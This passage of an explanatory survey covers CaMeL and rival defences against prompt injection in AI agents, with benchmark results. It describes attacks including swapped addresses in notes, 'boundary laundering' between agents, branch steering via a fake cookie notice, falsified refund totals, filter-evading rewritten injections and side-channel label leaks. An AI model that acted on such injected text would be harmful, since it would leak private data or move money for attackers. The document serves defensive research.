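3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer. The planner never sees the answer.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the labels, so an address taken from a stranger's email stays marked as coming from that email.
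5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the inputs. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, explains that a policy is a small function that returns either "allow" or "deny".

The plan determines the *control flow* (which tools the agent uses and in what order), while the labels and policies govern the *data flow* (which values reach those tools). Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels capabilities, but they are tags on data, whereas Hardy's capabilities are access tokens.

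The design can also protect the user's privacy. A smaller model on the user's own computer could read their emails and files, so the company that runs the planner wouldn't need to see them.

### Sending Bob a document

In the CaMeL paper's main example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner writes a program that finds the notes, extracts both details, fetches the document and sends it to Bob.

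Suppose an attacker has added text to the notes. If the text is a command to send every file in the user's drive to an outside address, the command has no effect, because the planner has already written the program without seeing the notes, and no step in it sends other files.

If the attacker replaces Bob's address with their own, the program tries to send the document there. The dual LLM pattern alone would send it, but CaMeL labels the address as coming from the notes. In Willison's account, the policy for sending email allows recipients the user already trusts and can prompt the user about anyone else.

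The attacker could also replace the document's name. The program would then fetch a different file, and if Bob has permission to read it, a policy that checks only recipients and readers would allow the program to send him the wrong document. CaMeL also would not stop the quarantined model from repeating false statements in the notes if the user had asked for a summary of them.

The policy can also interrupt the user when there is no attack. Bob's real address comes from the notes too, so if he isn't among the user's contacts, the user has to approve a harmless email.

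### The cost in unfinished tasks

CaMeL's main results come from AgentDojo, the benchmark that NIST also used. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The CaMeL paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and at a conference in 2026, and Narisetty and colleagues don't specify which version these figures come from.

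No attack succeeded within the paper's threat model, the list of attacks that CaMeL should stop. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two succeeded outside it. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as a successful attack.

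Other researchers have since confirmed CaMeL's security but have not reproduced its 77% task completion rate. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models. It blocked every attack in the runs that finished and completed 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as with its policies turned off.

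There seem to be two causes. The first is that the planner has to write one correct program before it has seen any data, and it can't look at the results and add a step. *MetaPermit* (2026), which proposes another rival design, found that CaMeL often ended a run by returning a bill or a list of emails without answering the user. Stronger planners should make fewer of these mistakes. The second cause is the policies, which Garby and colleagues found so strict that they made many tasks impossible. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the amount and the account number have to come from that file.

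All three reruns come from people promoting their own designs, and an adapter can reduce the performance of the system it connects. But their results agree, and a company that installs CaMeL will also have to adapt it to its own tools, so 77% is probably too optimistic for such a company.

Someone also has to write and update the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and say prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, wrote that he still hadn't fully figured out the permission settings on Amazon's cloud, so he was nervous about asking ordinary users to think about security policies.

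Garby and colleagues propose a partial remedy called *endorsement*. Before the agent has read anything hostile, the planner can mark a specific piece of outside data as acceptable for a specific purpose. Their agent completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions. Labels can't prevent this, because the user has told the agent to trust the file.

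### Where the labels get lost

Tracking works only if no value loses its label. Garby and colleagues found that this can happen in CaMeL's interpreter. If a line of the program runs only when the user's bank balance is low, and that line changes a variable, CaMeL labels the variable as secret. If the balance is high, the program skips the line, and the variable keeps its public label. Its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high, and the program can email that value to anyone. CaMeL's software also reruns a plan after a policy blocks it. Whether a block occurs can depend on a secret, so repeated runs can leak the secret one bit at a time.

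These leaks are narrow, and Garby and colleagues describe them as design flaws, not attacks anyone has carried out. Their alternative is a small programming language with computer-checked proofs that programs can't lose labels in these ways.

The planner can also undo the separation by itself. In one banking test, the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a separate branch for each tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them. An attacker's instructions in the file worked when the policies were off.

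A bigger gap appears when agents give work to other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked the first agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. The first agent got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent, along with an attacker's instruction from the database.

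The first two agents handled the instruction as data. But the first agent put the summary inside an ordinary written request, and the notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planner read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They ran the agents without policies, but a policy that checked where the address came from would probably not have stopped the email, because the address now appeared to come from the user.

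Their fix sends the instruction and the outside data through separate channels, which preserves the labels. On a benchmark they built from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time with the fix, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and 12.9% with agents without CaMeL. The gap therefore let few attacks through in that test. The fix caused more tasks to fail, but only modestly more with the strongest models.

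### Agents that work through a screen

A browser agent normally looks at the screen after every click, but CaMeL doesn't let its planner see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) gets around this by having the planner prepare for everything it might encounter, such as by writing one branch for a page with a cookie notice and another for a page without one. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers the plan's questions, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. Plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls for an AgentDojo task.

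The paper reports that the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. This figure is based on 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. The defended agent solved 62 of them when it could try five plans and the best result counted. With one plan, it solved 31, or 28%. Few people would let an agent try to book a hotel five times, so 28% is closer to what a user would experience. Foerster and colleagues expect better planners to raise these figures. The defence also used 1.88 times as many tokens, a modest increase compared with the loss in performance.

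An attacker can't add steps to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In their demonstration, the attacker disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the quarantined model supplies the advertisement's position, the agent clicks there, and the attacker's website opens.

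Policies offer little help here because a click at a certain point on the screen could do almost anything, whereas a tool for sending email has a recipient that software can check. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and having another model confirm each answer, but versions of the attack got past both checks. CaMeL therefore gives browser agents much less protection than it gives agents with well-defined tools. The plan still sets a limit, because an attacker can't steer the agent into opening the user's mailbox if the plan has no step for that.

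(Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's authors, also worked on the last two studies and now works at the AI Sequrity Company, where two of his co-authors on the screen study also work. Both papers report serious weaknesses in CaMeL, so this interest doesn't seem to have coloured the results much.)

### Attacks that change the facts of a task

CaMeL is strongest against text that gives the agent a new task, but an attacker can also leave the task unchanged and falsify the information the agent uses to carry it out. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that false data could make Claude in Chrome click wherever an attacker chose, and could make the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI run an attacker's code.

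Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, use the term *task tampering* for falsifying a task's outcome. In one of their 90 test cases, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to base the refund on the shop's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence puts the authorised total at $1,074.99. The buyer doesn't ask for anything unusual, since the agent was going to issue a refund anyway.

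This makes it harder to say what counts as an attack. Zhang and colleagues define an injection as text in which a source tries to settle a question it has no authority to settle. The buyer may describe the damage but not set the refund. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, a lie about the damage would be misinformation, not an injection.

The researchers, who did the work at Amazon, tested five models with seven defences. The table shows average results for all but one variant.

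| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's isolator | Uses a model to remove suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls with rules | 15.4% | 74.9% |
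| ARGUS | Checks that the evidence supports each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks data and checks tool calls | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent hardly helped because the attacks used tools that the task needed. DRIFT's isolator had the best balance. It reduced the success rate of direct demands to 2.4%, but false statements about the current situation still worked 12.1% of the time.

CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks because Zhang and colleagues wrote policies that accepted amounts and recipients only from trusted fields. This shows that data tracking can protect against task tampering when someone has decided in advance which source may set each value. But CaMeL failed to complete almost seven in eight ordinary tasks. This may partly explain why so few attacks succeeded, since an agent that rarely issues refunds has few chances to issue a wrong one.

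### Filters and trained resistance

A company that can't accept so many failures will probably rely on filters and on models trained to resist injection. These defenses leave the agent free to use outside information, and developers can add them without rebuilding it.

Filters look less effective against an attacker who adapts to them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite injections over six rounds, telling it only how often each version had worked. PIGuard, a filter, had stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. PIGuard also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because it removed useful text along with the attacks. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall,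 but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five main models.

PIGuard let through 17.3% of the rewritten attacks when the user had specified the whole action, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, the attacker can write the injection as another item on a to-do list, so a filter has nothing suspicious to detect. Progent, DRIFT and a data-tracking design called ROPE kept the rate at 11% or below for every kind of request.

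The same study also provides evidence that training helps models resist injection. With no added defence, AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, a lower rate than most filters achieved on weaker models.

But training can teach a model to recognise the wrong thing. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injections. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, one of which falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. SecAlign sent a reply 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the original Llama. When asked to report suspicious emails, SecAlign reported 54.6% of the injections and Llama reported 89.8%. These results cover one model with one kind of training, and the newest commercial models may do much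 better, but they are still a reason to test trained models on believable lies as well as obvious commands.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers can also limit an agent without a new interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, lists three properties:

- A: The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
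- C: The agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise the agent, or its actions have to pass another reliable check.

Willison's lethal trifecta helped inspire the rule, but property C is broader than his third element because it covers deleting files and making payments as well as sending data out. Meta describes three ways an email assistant could follow the rule. It could read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no private data, which removes B. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

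The Rule of Two is much easier to apply than CaMeL because a developer needs only a list of what the agent can reach, but it is also cruder. CaMeL can let an agent read a stranger's email and send a message in the same task, as long as the stranger's text doesn't determine where private data goes. Under the Rule of Two, the same agent needs supervision whatever it does with the text. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, covers a paper from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations whose designs make a similar trade-off by deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

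Meta acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also covers which checks an agent needs, but not whether those checks work. Meta's own support assistant had all three properties, so it needed a reliable check, which the comparison of email addresses should have provided. The first known thefts came six months after Meta published the rule.

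### The argument that agents will always be fooled

Abdelnabi, who helped introduce indirect prompt injection in 2023, and Bagdasarian now argue that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the approval is real and ignore it if it isn't, even though the words are the same in both cases. A defence that keeps the email from influencing the agent stops the fraud but also blocks the genuine refund.

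Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether it is right to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the conditions on which it is shared. A medical record can properly go from a patient to a doctor but not from the doctor to an employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same questions to an agent's actions. A successful injection gives the agent a false answer to one of them, such as who made the request.

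Their impossibility argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent: one where the claim in the email is true and the agent should act, and one where an attacker has made the claim up. If the agent acts on such an email with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add to 1, so the agent can reduce one only by increasing the other.

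The mathematics is sound, but it applies only when the agent can't tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and add that whether such pairs exist depends on what a particular agent can verify. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's records, it can tell the two situations apart. The "always" in the title therefore depends on a prediction that agents will keep encountering claims they can't check. That seems likely for an assistant that handles all of someone's email and much less likely for one that processes refunds against an order record.

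In their most striking experiment, an attacking model wrote emails to an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had permission only to read, and revised them after each failure. It got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The same emails worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. Those are alarming rates for recent models. The most common trick was to include a forged earlier message from the user, which ordinary code could also check against the mail system's record of what the user sent.

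Clearer instructions also helped. In another test, a colleague's email combined a request the agent was allowed to carry out with one it wasn't. GPT-5.4 carried out the forbidden request in 34% of scenarios, but in none when the user had said that outside messages needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

Zhang and colleagues respond to part of this argument. They agree that an agent may be unable to verify the context, so in each of their test cases the user states which source decides the disputed point. The agent then faces an easier question, whether the buyer may set the refund, instead of the unanswerable one of whether the buyer is honest. This works only when users are that specific, and Ma and colleagues' results on vague requests suggest that attackers gain a lot when users aren't.

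The argument is a good reason not to expect a perfect filter or a perfectly trained model, but not every mistake has to cause serious harm. If an agent with a $50 refund limit acts on a false claim, it can lose no more than $50 on that refund.

### Designs like CaMeL in products

Products have been slow to adopt full data tracking. Choi and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that current agents do not isolate trusted data from untrusted data. Google has released CaMeL's code for research, and Microsoft has released the code for FIDES, a similar design. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed form of FIDES in which unlabeled data counts as trusted, so a developer can remove the protection by forgetting one label.

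Some products use parts of the idea. In Google's Chrome, the second model reviews proposed actions without seeing the web page, much as CaMeL's planner works without seeing outside text. But it judges each action instead of enforcing a fixed plan, so it can still make mistakes.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published in August, recommends never letting untrusted content alone authorise an important action. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices an expiring subscription and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody has asked the agent to sign a contract. OpenAI recommends limiting permissions to the task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. The guide describes how companies should set up agents and doesn't announce a product that tracks data as CaMeL does.

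Adoption has probably been slow partly because CaMeL requires so much rebuilding. Narisetty and colleagues note that a developer has to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL, while Progent can check the tool calls of an existing one. In their small test with a weak open model, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed to get past Progent was no more successful.
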